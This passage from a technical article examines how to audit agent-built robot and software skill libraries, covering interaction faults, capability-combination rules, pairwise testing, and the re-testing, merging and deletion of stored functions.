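| Picking, full RATs | 45 of 100 | 37 of 100 | −8 | −22 to +6 |
| All RoboSuite tasks, CaP-Agent0 | 141 of 350 | 172 of 350 | +9 | +2 to +16 |
| All household tasks, CaP-Agent0 | 84 of 400 | 103 of 400 | +5 | −1 to +11 |
| All household tasks, full RATs | 131 of 400 | 152 of 400 | +5 | −1 to +12 |

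The handover result is a difference of two fewer successes, which is consistent with a large loss, no effect or a sizeable gain. A tester would need about 1,700 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 24% to 20%.

The picking results are more worrying because both systems got worse. Each system's interval includes zero, but averaging the two changes gives a loss of 8.5 points, with an interval from about −17 to 0. The true uncertainty is larger because both systems used the same library on the same ten picking tasks, and runs of one task are likely to succeed or fail together. Searching many types of task for losses will also turn up some by chance. The losses justify more picking tests but are too weak to establish that the library harms picking.

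In the household tests, both averages rose by about 5 points, but both intervals include zero. Dismissing the picking losses because of sample size would mean dismissing these gains too. The evidence is stronger for the RoboSuite gain and for CaP-Agent0's improvement at closing household objects, from 36% to 62%.

The published data don't explain why picking got worse. RATs used only four stored functions in its picking runs, mostly to locate objects, and the main grasping function always approached from above. The library may have steered programs towards this approach when another would have worked better. Testing that would require runs with only the main grasping function removed from the library.

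Averages also don't show how many tasks changed. Tank and Nama compared results task by task across 18 combinations of agent, benchmark and library. Skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. One library fixed 45 spreadsheet tasks and broke 41, but its average rose by only one percentage point. Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, so some of these changes are random, and a fault in the automatic grader caused others. Still, an auditor of a robot library should save results for each starting arrangement. A net loss of eight picks could mean eight broken cases, or twenty broken and twelve fixed, and the second case would leave far more behaviour to investigate.

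A library's effect can't be calculated by adding up the effects of its skills. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, cites a case in which expanding sets of helpful skills to 202 lowered the pass rate by 21 points. The review warns that this figure isn't typical.

### The same problem in telephone networks

Telephone engineers encountered this problem decades ago and called it *feature interaction*. Computer-controlled switches in the 1960s let companies add features such as call forwarding to the basic service. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines an interaction as any way in which features modify or influence one another in shaping the whole system's behaviour. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes how developers usually build and test parts separately and are then surprised by how they behave together.

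In one of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. Alice calls Bob, and Carol's phone rings, because Do Not Disturb doesn't apply to forwarded calls. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) describes a clash over a single signal, the "flash" that a user sends by briefly pressing the hook. Depending on the situation, it can start a new call, add a person, switch between callers or drop the last person added. The order in which features are applied can also matter. According to *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014), a call log stays empty if Do Not Disturb blocks the call first, but both features work if the call log comes first.

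Most of the problems in skill libraries have a close counterpart:

| Telephone network | Skill library |
|---|---|
| Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling share one signal | Pushing and grasping share one gripper |
| Do Not Disturb doesn't cover forwarded calls | `pick_up` doesn't cover a closed gripper |
| Call Waiting, designed for voice calls, also interrupts video | A grasp height set for one object misses a thinner one |
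| Several features could handle a busy line, and only one acts | Several skills fit a request, and the prompt has room for a few |

Zave stresses that some interactions are useful. Several features may be able to handle a busy line, for example by forwarding the call or taking a message. If the system gives each a priority, only the highest-priority feature acts, and engineers can add another without rewriting the rest. The lower-priority features don't behave as described, but this is intentional. An auditor of a skill library likewise has to distinguish a function that leaves a cup in the gripper on purpose from one that leaves the gripper closed by accident.

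Descriptions of individual parts may be too narrow to reveal a problem. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) gives the example of an email program that can decrypt incoming messages and forward them. A message that arrives encrypted could leave in readable form, although decryption and forwarding both work as described. Nobody would expect the description of forwarding to mention every other feature, so the requirement that secret messages stay secret has to be stated for the whole program. Likewise, "never drop a held object" is a rule for the robot as a whole rather than for any one skill.

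Telephone engineers could work from a known list of features. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, recommends considering a well-understood new service against each existing feature in turn. When Griffeth examined eight common features, 20 of the 28 possible pairs had specified interactions, 37 in total. These were documented rules rather than faults, but someone had to work them out. In a skill library, the list of functions can change after any successful task, and every new task program can call the functions in a different order.

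## Choosing which combinations to test

The 27 functions that RATs learned in simulated houses form 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs and 2,925 groups of three. Order matters, because closing a drawer before picking up a cup isn't the same as closing it afterwards, so the 351 pairs become 702 ordered pairs. Even ignoring order, there are 2²⁷ − 28, or about 134 million, groups of two or more functions.

An auditor can test every ordered pair in a simulator. Running each pair 35 times, to support a claim of 90% reliability, takes 24,570 runs, a little over twice as many as ASPIRE used on 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks with Opus 5.5. Testing groups of three in every order would take more than 600,000 runs. These figures cover one arrangement of one room, and a 28th function would add 27 pairs and 351 groups of three, so an auditor has to choose which combinations to test.

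### Shortening the list

An auditor can choose pairs by tracing function calls, keeping a pair if one function calls the other, directly or indirectly, or if both call the same skill. This finds functions that share a faulty helper, but it misses `close_drawer` and `pick_up` from the earlier example, which share only primitives. Counting shared primitives would catch that pair, but it would also keep nearly every other pair in the library, because almost everything a robot does moves the arm.

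Functions can also depend on each other through data. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), which is about skills that people share rather than an agent's own code, models the links between skills as semantic or operational dependencies as well as function calls. For example, a later skill may treat an earlier one's output as an instruction or a sign of permission. In a robot program, one function might return the coordinates of an object's centre, and the model might pass them to another function that expects the top.

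A second filter looks at shared state. For each function f, the auditor lists the things it may change, W(f), and the things it relies on, R(f). The sequence "f, then g" stays on the list if

W(f) ∩ R(g) ≠ ∅.

`close_drawer` changes the gripper's state and `pick_up` relies on it, so that pair stays on the list of tests. Recording the state each function leaves the robot in ("gripper closed", "arm blocking the camera") shortens the list further, because many functions leave the robot in the same one. If 27 functions left the robot in only four states, a tester could run each function from those four states, which takes 108 tests instead of the 702 needed to cover every ordered pair. This filter misses changes that nobody thought to list, such as the robot's elbow nudging a bowl.

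Logs show which functions the agent uses together. For example, the four stored functions that RATs used in its picking runs form only six pairs. But logs can't show combinations the agent hasn't written yet. Logs that treat each task separately also omit effects that carry over from one task to the next.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* separates how likely an agent is to follow a sequence of skills from how much harm the sequence would do. Logs help estimate only the likelihood, so a pair of skills that has never appeared in them but could spill boiling water still needs a test. It is safest to drop a pair only if all three filters would drop it, and then to test a random sample of the dropped pairs. Even if all 35 pairs in a sample work, the Wilson interval still includes fault rates of up to about 10% among the dropped pairs.

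### When two permitted capabilities reach a forbidden one

Suppose a kitchen robot can pick up a hot pan and can hand whatever it is holding to a person. Each ability is acceptable alone, but together they let the robot hand someone a hot pan, which its owner forbids.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with rules that have several conditions. Here the rule is {p, h} → f, where p is picking up the pan, h is handing things over and f is the forbidden result. From a starting set A, one keeps adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. The result is written cl(A), and A counts as safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. (This closure consists of capabilities, whereas a call closure consists of functions.)

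- cl({p}) = {p}, which is safe.
- cl({h}) = {h}, which is safe.
- cl({p, h}) = {p, h, f}, which is unsafe.

Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, but only if some rule has more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, anyone could trace an unsafe result back to one starting capability, and the set containing that capability would already have been unsafe.

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The proof shows that approving parts separately cannot guarantee a safe whole, but not how often the whole is unsafe. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of software agents using tools, drawn from two datasets, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. These steps reflected ordinary dependencies rather than hazards, and in the larger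 dataset they were identified by an automatic rule.

Once someone has written the rules down, software can check them quickly and repeat the check whenever the library gains a function, because the time to compute a closure grows in proportion to the total size of the rules. The software should keep rules whose conditions aren't yet met, since a later function may meet them.

An auditor might also want a list of *minimal unsafe sets*, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. Spera classes the problem of recognising such a set as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. This appears to be a mistake, because a set of k capabilities can be checked with k + 1 closure computations, one for the whole set and one with each member left out. Listing every minimal unsafe set is harder because there can be so many. If a forbidden result needs ten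 ingredients and there are two ways to obtain each, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

Spera's model only partly suits robots, because in it a system never loses a capability once it has it. A robot that runs `close_drawer`, for instance, loses its ability to grasp. The model's rules can represent functions that together enable something forbidden, but not functions that disable each other.

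### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Computer security researchers ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s. They wanted *noninterference*, which means roughly that secret inputs have no effect that an unauthorised observer could detect. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) reprints an example by co-author Daryl McCullough in which two systems each meet a version of this requirement but leak when connected.

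System A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", then "odd" or "even" for the number of secret messages it has handled. The announcement reveals nothing about the inputs, because A also sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times, and each one switches the answer between odd and even. System B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" instead of announcing it.

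When the two systems are connected, each one's secret outputs go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every message that passes between them, so those messages no longer hide whether anyone outside has sent a secret message. If nobody outside sends one, the two counts are equal, so an observer who sees "odd" from one system and "even" from the other knows that somebody did.

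Some stronger requirements still hold when systems that meet them are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. It requires, among other things, that a secret input just before a public one not change how the system responds to the public one. System B fails this condition because a secret message just before "stop" changes its answer. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference also still holds if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can come back to affect it. Their result doesn't cover A and B, which send messages to each other.

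The problem also affects a condition that several practical security tools enforce. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two systems running in parallel can violate this condition even if each satisfies it alone.

Whether safe parts remain safe when combined therefore depends on the exact safety property and on how the parts connect. These proofs are about secrets, so they can't show that any particular pair of robot functions is safe. But they are a reason to check loops early, such as programs where two functions keep adjusting the same object in response to each other.

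### How often community skills combine badly

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common risky combinations are in ClawHub, a public registry. Their system, SkillReact, examines skills that different people wrote and shared, mostly for software agents.

The researchers downloaded 1,520 skills and searched the code and documentation of each for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or using passwords. They also defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data, which together could leak private files. 869 of the skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs.

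SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. Nearly 72% of the flagged pairs involved reading files and sending data.

Many of the flags were wrong. The search matches patterns in text, so a link in the documentation can count as network access. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labelled the capabilities of 50 skills, its agreement with the search averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

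Wang, Qian and colleagues therefore audited 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each flag, then a person made the final decision and judged 39 to be real risks. Weighted by how common each combination is, the share of valid flags was 18.2% (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

The 18.2% is a percentage of flags, not of pairs. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, and the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 flags. If 18.2% of those are valid, there are about 14,400 valid flags. Multiplying 22.25%, the share of pairs flagged, by 18.2% gives an estimate that 4.05% of all pairs are risky. This assumes that the flags on a pair are either all valid or all false, and that pairs with many flags are no more likely to be risky than pairs with one. Suppose four pairs are flagged. One is risky and has three valid flags, and the other three are harmless and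 have one false flag each. Half of the flags are valid, but only a quarter of the pairs are risky.

Every risky pair has at least one valid flag, so risky pairs can't outnumber valid flags. The share of risky pairs is therefore at most 6.78% on the central estimate, or at most about 10% at the top of the audit's interval.

One weakness of the audit is that a single person did it after seeing both models' verdicts. The models gave the same verdict on 159 flags, and the auditor upheld all of them. Either the models were right each time or the auditor tended to go along with them, and finding out which would require a second, blind audit. A valid flag means only that the capabilities are present and the risk is plausible, not that an agent would combine them.

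SkillReact tested only pairs, but with these ten rules, testing larger groups would add no new cases. Three of the forbidden combinations need three capabilities, and each of those contains a shorter forbidden combination. Any group of individually safe skills that breaks a rule therefore includes a pair that breaks one. If a library had a rule against three capabilities together, and no smaller combination of them was forbidden, its auditors would have to check groups of three.

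Wang, Qian and colleagues propose running the check, which takes under a millisecond, whenever someone installs a skill. It combines the capabilities of the installed skills with those of the new one and reports any forbidden combination that the new skill makes possible. A second mode lists the pairs of skills responsible. The quick check does not report a combination that the installed skills already allow, even if the new skill provides an easier route to it, so an auditor of a growing library also needs the list of pairs.

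The percentages don't apply to a library that an agent writes for itself. A community skill can add a capability the agent lacked, whereas a RATs function may use only the available primitives and other known skills. The agent could already combine those primitives in a program, so storing a function makes a combination easier or more likely but doesn't make a new one possible. It is therefore better to check for forbidden combinations of basic capabilities once, on the primitives.

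The method carries over, with physical labels in place of digital ones. An auditor might label functions that carry open containers and functions that tilt the wrist, then have software flag any program that uses both kinds. Judging by the audit, four out of five flags from such labels may be false alarms.

### Testing many pairs at once

Rules like these find only the combinations that someone thought to forbid. Finding ordinary faults requires tests, and one test can cover many combinations at once.

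Testers describe the conditions a program runs under as a set of *factors*, such as the operating system or a dosage setting, each with a few possible values. Because factors are conditions, a fault that needs two of them may involve only one function. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a recalled medical device that failed when the altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting separately could miss this failure.

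Most recorded software failures depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that testers could have found 97% of the faults behind 109 medical device recalls by trying every pair of settings, and that the most complex fault needed four conditions. It also covers a web browser and a web server, where one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures and none needed more than six. The medical figures may make faults look a little simpler than they are, since only 109 of 342 recall records had enough detail to use, and simple failures may be easier to document.

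Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that, in 329 error reports from a NASA data system, a single factor triggered 67% of the failures, at most two factors triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%. They warn that testing only pairs may still miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where much of this work took place, recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but adds that no such plan guarantees finding every defect.

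*Pairwise testing* covers every pair of values in at least one test. It saves effort because a single test with five factors covers ten pairs of values. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe an application that must run on three operating systems and three databases, with two options each for the browser, network protocol and processor. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 configurations, but ten tests cover all the pairs.

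The savings grow with the number of factors. If there are n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ · log n. Adding a factor therefore adds few tests, while adding values or covering larger combinations adds many. With ten on-off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings, while testing every combination of all ten takes 1,024.

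### A nine-test plan for a robot

The same arithmetic works for a small, invented robot library. Here the plan runs two functions in sequence and varies the scene. There are three choices for each function, and the object on the table is thick or thin, the light bright or dim, and the object's position central or near the edge. This again makes 72 combinations. Nine tests cover every pair of values:

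| Test | First function | Second function | Object | Light | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `close_drawer` | `pick_up` | Thin | Dim | Centre |
| 2 | `close_drawer` | `close_drawer` | Thick | Bright | Edge |
| 3 | `close_drawer` | `count_objects` | Thick | Bright | Centre |
| 4 | `place_on_surface` | `pick_up` | Thick | Bright | Centre |
| 5 | `place_on_surface` | `close_drawer` | Thin | Bright | Edge |
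| 6 | `place_on_surface` | `count_objects` | Thick | Dim | Edge |
| 7 | `open_drawer` | `pick_up` | Thick | Bright | Edge |
| 8 | `open_drawer` | `close_drawer` | Thick | Dim | Centre |
| 9 | `open_drawer` | `count_objects` | Thin | Bright | Centre |

Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because three first functions and three second functions make nine pairs. The tester must not reset the robot between the two functions, and must give it something to hold before running `place_on_surface`.

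Test 1 would fail because of the closed gripper, but the tester couldn't tell that from the result, since the thin object or the dim light could also explain the failure. The tester would then repeat the test, changing one value at a time, until it passed.

The plan can miss faults that occur only when three values are combined. Suppose `pick_up` knows thin objects off the table when they are near the edge. Tests 1, 4 and 7 run `pick_up`, but none has a thin object near the edge, so all three could pass once someone fixed the gripper. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 18 tests, because the two functions and any one scene factor have 3 × 3 × 2 combinations.

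### Why physical state makes coverage harder

The software studies mostly concern failures that recur under the same conditions. But a robot can fail once and then succeed in what looks like the same scene. If a combination makes it fail half the time, one run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five runs have about a 3% chance. Running each of the nine tests 35 times would take 315 runs, compared with 2,520 for all 72 combinations.

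Physical quantities also vary continuously, so the tester has to divide them into a few classes and assume that the robot behaves the same way within each class. "Thin" and "thick" may be the wrong classes. In the earlier drawer example, the push changed direction where two distances were equal, and a tester who chose "near" and "far" drawers could miss that boundary. Reading the code helps because the tester can then choose values on either side of each comparison in it.

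Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Running all 27 functions in a library in one order and then in reverse would put every function before every other at some point, but a function in between may reopen the gripper and hide the fault. To run every ordered pair back to back, a tester needs at least 27 sequences of 27 calls, since each sequence contains only 26 neighbouring pairs. If a call fails partway through a sequence, the remaining calls start from a state the tester didn't plan for.

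The tester also has to know what should have happened. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe the easiest check as running the program and seeing whether it crashes. That check would miss a silent failure like the one in `pick_up`. A simulator allows better checks, such as whether the cup rose and whether anything else moved. On a real robot, someone has to measure these things or judge them from camera images.

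Some conditions never appear on the list of factors. Worn finger pads, a slightly shifted camera or a drawer that has begun to stick can each make an otherwise sound function fail. Simulators usually leave such conditions out, and a tester with a physical robot may not notice them or be able to create them at will.

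## Re-testing, merging and removing functions as the library grows

ASPIRE checks each entry before storing it but never rechecks it. Lu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because entries can become stale, redundant or misleading as the library grows, which can worsen the agent's performance on individual tasks.

Average success on new tasks also rose as the library grew. Lu and colleagues saved copies of the library after 0, 25, 50 and 90 short practice tasks and gave each copy to an agent facing longer tasks it had never seen. The agent wrote one program per task, with no debugging or retries. With the full library, its success rate was 23% when the objects had moved and 38% when the task itself had changed. The overall average was 31%, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent.

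Both findings can be true, because an average over ten tasks can rise while one of them gets much worse. A rising average therefore doesn't show that the old entries still work. Checking them requires regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something that worked.

### What triggers a second look

Skill-V, the system by Ma and colleagues that filters out unsuitable skills, also revises the skills it has stored. These are written as text and cover household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation, and tasks in a simulated online shop. Each entry records the skill's purpose, its procedure, a checklist of behaviour that software can observe, and a version number.

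The checklist states when the skill applies and gives weighted criteria, such as required steps and forbidden actions. After a run, the system divides the total weight of the criteria the run met by the total weight of those that applied. The run passes if this score is at least 0.7 and the run broke no criterion marked as essential.

The system then compares this verdict with the task's outcome. The checklist may be too lenient if a run passed it but the task failed, or too strict if the run didn't pass but the task succeeded. Either disagreement can trigger a revision. Because the outcome reflects the whole run, a disagreement doesn't prove that a particular skill was at fault, so Ma and colleagues use disagreements only to choose which entries to examine.

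A language model proposes the revision, and the system applies the old and new checklists to saved runs. It compares how often each checklist disagrees with the outcome, how many successful runs it wrongly rejects, and its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects. None of the three may get worse. Here is an invented case with 12 successful runs and 8 failed ones:

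| | Current checklist | Proposed checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Failed runs passed | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Disagreement with the outcome | 30% | 20% |
| Successful runs wrongly rejected | 25% | 33% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 83% |

The system would refuse this revision, although it is more accurate overall, because it rejects one more way of working that had succeeded.

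Without this gate, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions during training, and 9 of them made at least one measure worse. With the gate, it accepted 10, and none made a measure worse. The gate guarantees that result, so its effect on task success is more informative. Success in ALFWorld was 75.0% without the gate and 95.3% with it. But the model that carries out the tasks was trained alongside the library, and the final model from the full system scored 78.6% with no skills, so some of the 20-point difference probably comes from what the model learned in training rather than from better entries.

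The gate also doesn't check new skills, which become available immediately, before they have a checklist. The replay scores recorded runs without running the agent again, so a revised procedure can pass before anyone has tried it. At the end of training, the library held about 200 entries, of which at most 10 had been through an accepted revision.

### Following a change to the callers

Skill-V tests each checklist against that entry's own evidence. In a library of functions, the callers need testing too. If C(g) is the call closure of g, the functions to re-test after a change to f are

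D(f) = {g ≠ f : f ∈ C(g)}.

For example, `push_object_closed` in the RATs library belongs to D(`get_axis_aligned_pull_direction`). Suppose the maintenance agent rewrites the direction function so that it can also return diagonal directions, for drawers that stand at an angle. The new version passes all its own tests. But one of its callers might choose the arm's starting position by checking whether the direction lies along x or y, and only a test of that caller would reveal that it doesn't handle diagonal directions.

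A re-test of such a change could go as follows:

1. Save the old version so that the library can return to it.
2. List every function in D(f), along with any saved task programs that people still run.
3. Run the function's own tests on the old and new versions, from the same starting arrangements.
4. Run the callers' tests in the same way.
5. Repeat each test that used to pass and now fails, since a robot can fail by chance. Restore the old version if the failure persists.

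As with the picking tests, the auditor should compare individual arrangements as well as totals.

The number of runs needed to re-test a changed function depends on how many other functions call it. If ten functions call it and each function's test takes 35 runs, testing all eleven takes 11 × 35 = 385 runs, or twice as many if nobody kept the old results. A widely used helper, such as one that finds objects, therefore takes many more runs to re-test than a function that nothing else calls.

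Some functions need re-testing even though nobody has edited them, because a new camera, object detector or gripper can affect every function that relies on it. Skill-V's trigger is useful here too. If a function reports success but an independent check finds that the task failed, the function should go back for testing. This would eventually catch the RATs placing function that reports success without checking where the object ended up.

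### Testing the library as a whole

A list of callers can't show effects that pass through retrieval or the physical scene. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also manages text skills, instead tests the changed library as a whole. After a batch of practice tasks, a language model proposes additions, edits and deletions, and the system applies them to a copy of the library. The copy replaces the current library only if an agent using it gets a higher average score on a separate set of tasks.

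This test covers retrieval and any interactions that the tasks happen to include. But with few tasks, a copy can easily pass by luck. If there are 40 tasks and the agent has a 70% chance of solving each one with either library, the copy would score higher than the original about 45% of the time. Even a copy that lowered the chance to 65% would pass more than a quarter of the time. Over dozens of rounds, some harmful changes would get through. An auditor can reduce this risk by using more tasks, requiring a minimum improvement, and keeping a second set of tasks that the system never uses to choose between libraries.

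SELM also retires skills. It keeps a running average of the scores on tasks that used each skill,

u ← (1 − α)u + αr,

where r is the skill's latest average score and α sets how quickly old results lose influence. A second score rises or falls when the model votes for or against the skill during an update. If u drops below a threshold or the vote total becomes negative, the skill leaves the active library.

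Retired skills go into a list that Hu and colleagues call the graveyard, and no new skill may use a name on it. This makes sense because a model that once wrote a bad skill may write it again, but the same code could return under a different name. A structural comparison like the one in LRLL's sleep phase would catch copies that differ only in their names and constants.

The average u has the same weakness as the success counts in RATs, since it credits or blames a skill for the whole task. Frequent use alone doesn't show that a skill is valuable either. *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes a benchmark in which agents could use skills often without benefiting much from them.

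### SkillOps and the health of a library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats maintenance as a separate job that runs between tasks. Its program takes a library, repairs it, and returns a new version that any agent can use. The program records what each skill needs, does and produces, how to check the result, and how the skill is known to fail. It then links skills that can supply each other's inputs, skills whose inputs and outputs have matching types, and skills that duplicate or could replace one another.

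Each skill receives five scores between 0 and 1:

| Measure | How SkillOps calculates it | Problem it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, U | Share of recent task calls that used the skill successfully | Entries that only crowd retrieval |
| Redundancy, R | Relative size of the skill's largest group of duplicates | Near-copies |
| Compatibility, C | Share of its dependency links in which the data types also match | Skills that can't pass data to each other |
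| Failure risk, F | Share of uses that failed | Broken skills |
| Validation gap, G | 1 if the skill has no check on its result, otherwise 0 | Errors that pass unnoticed |

The health of the library is the average over all its skills of

[U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)] / 5.

An auditor should read the five scores separately for each skill, because the average can hide a failing skill. In a library of 200, one skill that went from perfect to worst on every measure would lower the average by only 0.005. A function for a rare job also gets a low utility score, even when nothing is wrong with it.

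SkillOps spreads risk along dependencies as well. A skill with a good record may still fail if it receives bad data from another. Each skill starts with a risk r(s) based on its own scores, and the program repeatedly applies

risk(s) ← (1 − α) · r(s) + α · max risk(p),

where the maximum is over the skills p that supply s with data and α is between 0 and 1. Each round shrinks any remaining difference by at least the factor α, so the numbers settle even if skills depend on each other in a circle.

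For example, suppose α is 0.5 and a skill that locates drawers has a settled risk of 0.8. A skill that uses its output and has a risk of 0.2 by itself ends up at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The next skill, also at 0.2 by itself, ends up at 0.35. The score falls with each step, but a wrong drawer position can be just as wrong three functions later. Taking the maximum also means that three risky upstream skills count the same as one. These scores can help an auditor decide what to inspect first, but they aren't probabilities of failure.

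The program then acts on what it finds. It merges duplicates, restores missing parts, retires little-used copies, and adds checks and type conversions. Song and colleagues tested the result on 185 ALFWorld tasks and switched off one part at a time:

| Share of tasks solved | 200 skills | 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full SkillOps | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Without library maintenance | 71.9% | 72.4% |
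| Without merging | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Without retiring skills | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Without spreading risk | 79.0% | 79.4% |

With 200 skills, maintenance raises the success rate by 7.6 points, or 14 of the 185 tasks. Switching off merging alone lowers it by the same amount. Spreading risk adds half a point, about one task. Song and colleagues write that it doesn't improve success in the current system because the planner doesn't yet use the added checks when it selects skills. The idea is reasonable, but this experiment gives almost no evidence for it.

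SkillOps has its own planner, so these figures don't show what maintenance would do for another agent. Song and colleagues also gave seven other agents the original and maintained versions of a 200-skill library. The gains from maintenance ranged from 0 to 2.9 points. An agent that used a language model to rank skills improved from 49.8% to 50.3%. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

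The test conditions weaken the evidence further. The library began with 229 text skills from SkillsBench, which people had written for computer work, but the test tasks were household chores. To make larger libraries, Song and colleagues added duplicates and deliberately degraded versions. Some had new names, missing checks or the wrong data type, which are problems that SkillOps's rules look for. The experiment therefore tests whether the program can find planted defects more than how it would handle a library that had grown naturally. None of the planted defects resembles a function that leaves the gripper closed for the next one.

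The grader also counted a plan as successful only if it exactly matched a reference sequence of actions. It didn't run the plans, so a different plan that would have worked counted as a failure.

One pass of the program took less than a second and cut a library from 2,000 skills to 749, through 1,209 merges and 42 removals. But the library had only 229 distinct originals, so at least 520 of the remaining skills were still copies or degraded versions.

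### Removing what the agent doesn't use

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of managing text skills in otherwise identical agents. The agents worked on machine-learning competitions and wrote fast programs for graphics processors, attempting each task 50 or 100 times. Each task started with its own empty library.

| Method | What it does | Average gain over an unmanaged library |
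|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes a skill after five attempts in a row without use | 4.1% |
| Promotion | Puts skills with a good record into every prompt | 3.0% |
| Merging | Combines a new skill with a similar existing one | 2.2% |

These are relative gains in score, averaged over three models and two benchmarks. They are modest, but deletion can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. In the competitions, gpt-oss-120b finished with 31 skills with deletion and 312 without any management. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, used about one stored skill in every two attempts, and managing the library raised its scores by 2.1% on average, compared with 5.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

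Deleting unused functions is riskier in a robot library that serves many tasks. A rule that removed functions after five unused iterations would have deleted the RATs function for choosing a pulling grasp, which later helped the robot open a cabinet. A function that frees a jammed gripper might go unused for months and then matter a lot. An auditor can list such functions as exempt from deletion, and should check whether the situation an unused function handles has come up at all.

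Deletion can also break code. Text skills have no callers, but a program that calls a deleted function stops with an error. If D(f) isn't empty, it is safer to hide f from retrieval and keep its code until someone has changed the callers.

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record of entries being added and removed. SkillFlow trains a model to plan tasks such as answering questions, shopping online and fixing software, and stores short written tips in a library. It creates tips when training stops improving. It estimates how much each tip contributes to well-rewarded runs and removes tips whose contribution stays below the library's average.

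In one run of 250 training steps, the library grew to 22 tips by step 50 and shrank to 8 by step 55. It then grew to 18 by step 130, shrank to 10 by step 137, and ended with 11. The system created about 63 tips in total, so about 52 disappeared. The two large removals account for only 22 of those. The other 30 or so disappeared at other times, and an auditor who looked only at the library's size would miss most of them.

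If someone had reviewed every tip when it was created, more than four fifths of the reviews would have been spent on tips that didn't last. In a robot library with a similar pattern, it would be more efficient to run a short automatic check on new functions, restrict them to simulation, and have a person read those that survive the first round of removals. The restriction matters because a function that lasts only a day can still break something.

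The entries that are kept don't all have high success rates. SkillFlow ranked a tip on how to examine objects under a desk lamp among its most valuable, although the agent succeeded only 42.5% of the time when using it. As in RATs, a low rate can mean the task is hard, so a fixed success-rate cut-off would sometimes remove the entries that help most.

### What merging does to earlier reviews

Merging gives a reviewer fewer functions to read, but it can also cancel work that someone has already done. Suppose a library has two functions, both reviewed and approved:

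```
def place_cup(pose):
    move_to(above(pose))
    lower_until_contact(max_force=3)
    open_gripper()

def place_pan(pose):
    move_to(above(pose))
    lower_until_contact(max_force=8)
    open_gripper()
```

The maintenance agent notices that they are nearly identical and replaces them with one:

```
def place(pose, max_force=8):
    move_to(above(pose))
    lower_until_contact(max_force=max_force)
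    open_gripper()
```

This invented function is correct, and the library is shorter. But if the agent changes `place_cup(p)` to `place(p)` in an old program, the robot will press the cup down with up to 8 newtons instead of 3. The reviewer approved 3 newtons for cups, and that limit no longer appears anywhere. To find the mistake, someone has to check every line that called either function.

Text skills can lose conditions in the same way. Tam and colleagues found that merging similar skills could weaken the statement of when a skill applies or drop details of how to carry it out. A lesson promoted into every prompt also kept influencing the agent after its original conditions had passed.

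Some merges are much easier to review than others. SkillOps looks for skills with identical text and keeps one of them unchanged. If two functions have identical code and call the same versions of other functions, a review of either covers both, and software can redirect the calls. Merges are harder to review when a model writes a new function to replace several old ones, as it may in RATs.

Refactoring, which reorganises code without intending to change what it does, has a less obvious drawback, because removing repeated code can give functions a new way to affect each other. Suppose the agent leaves `place_cup` and `place_pan` separate but moves their shared first line into a helper called `approach`. Both still behave as before, but an edit to `approach` made for the pan can now change what happens to the cup.

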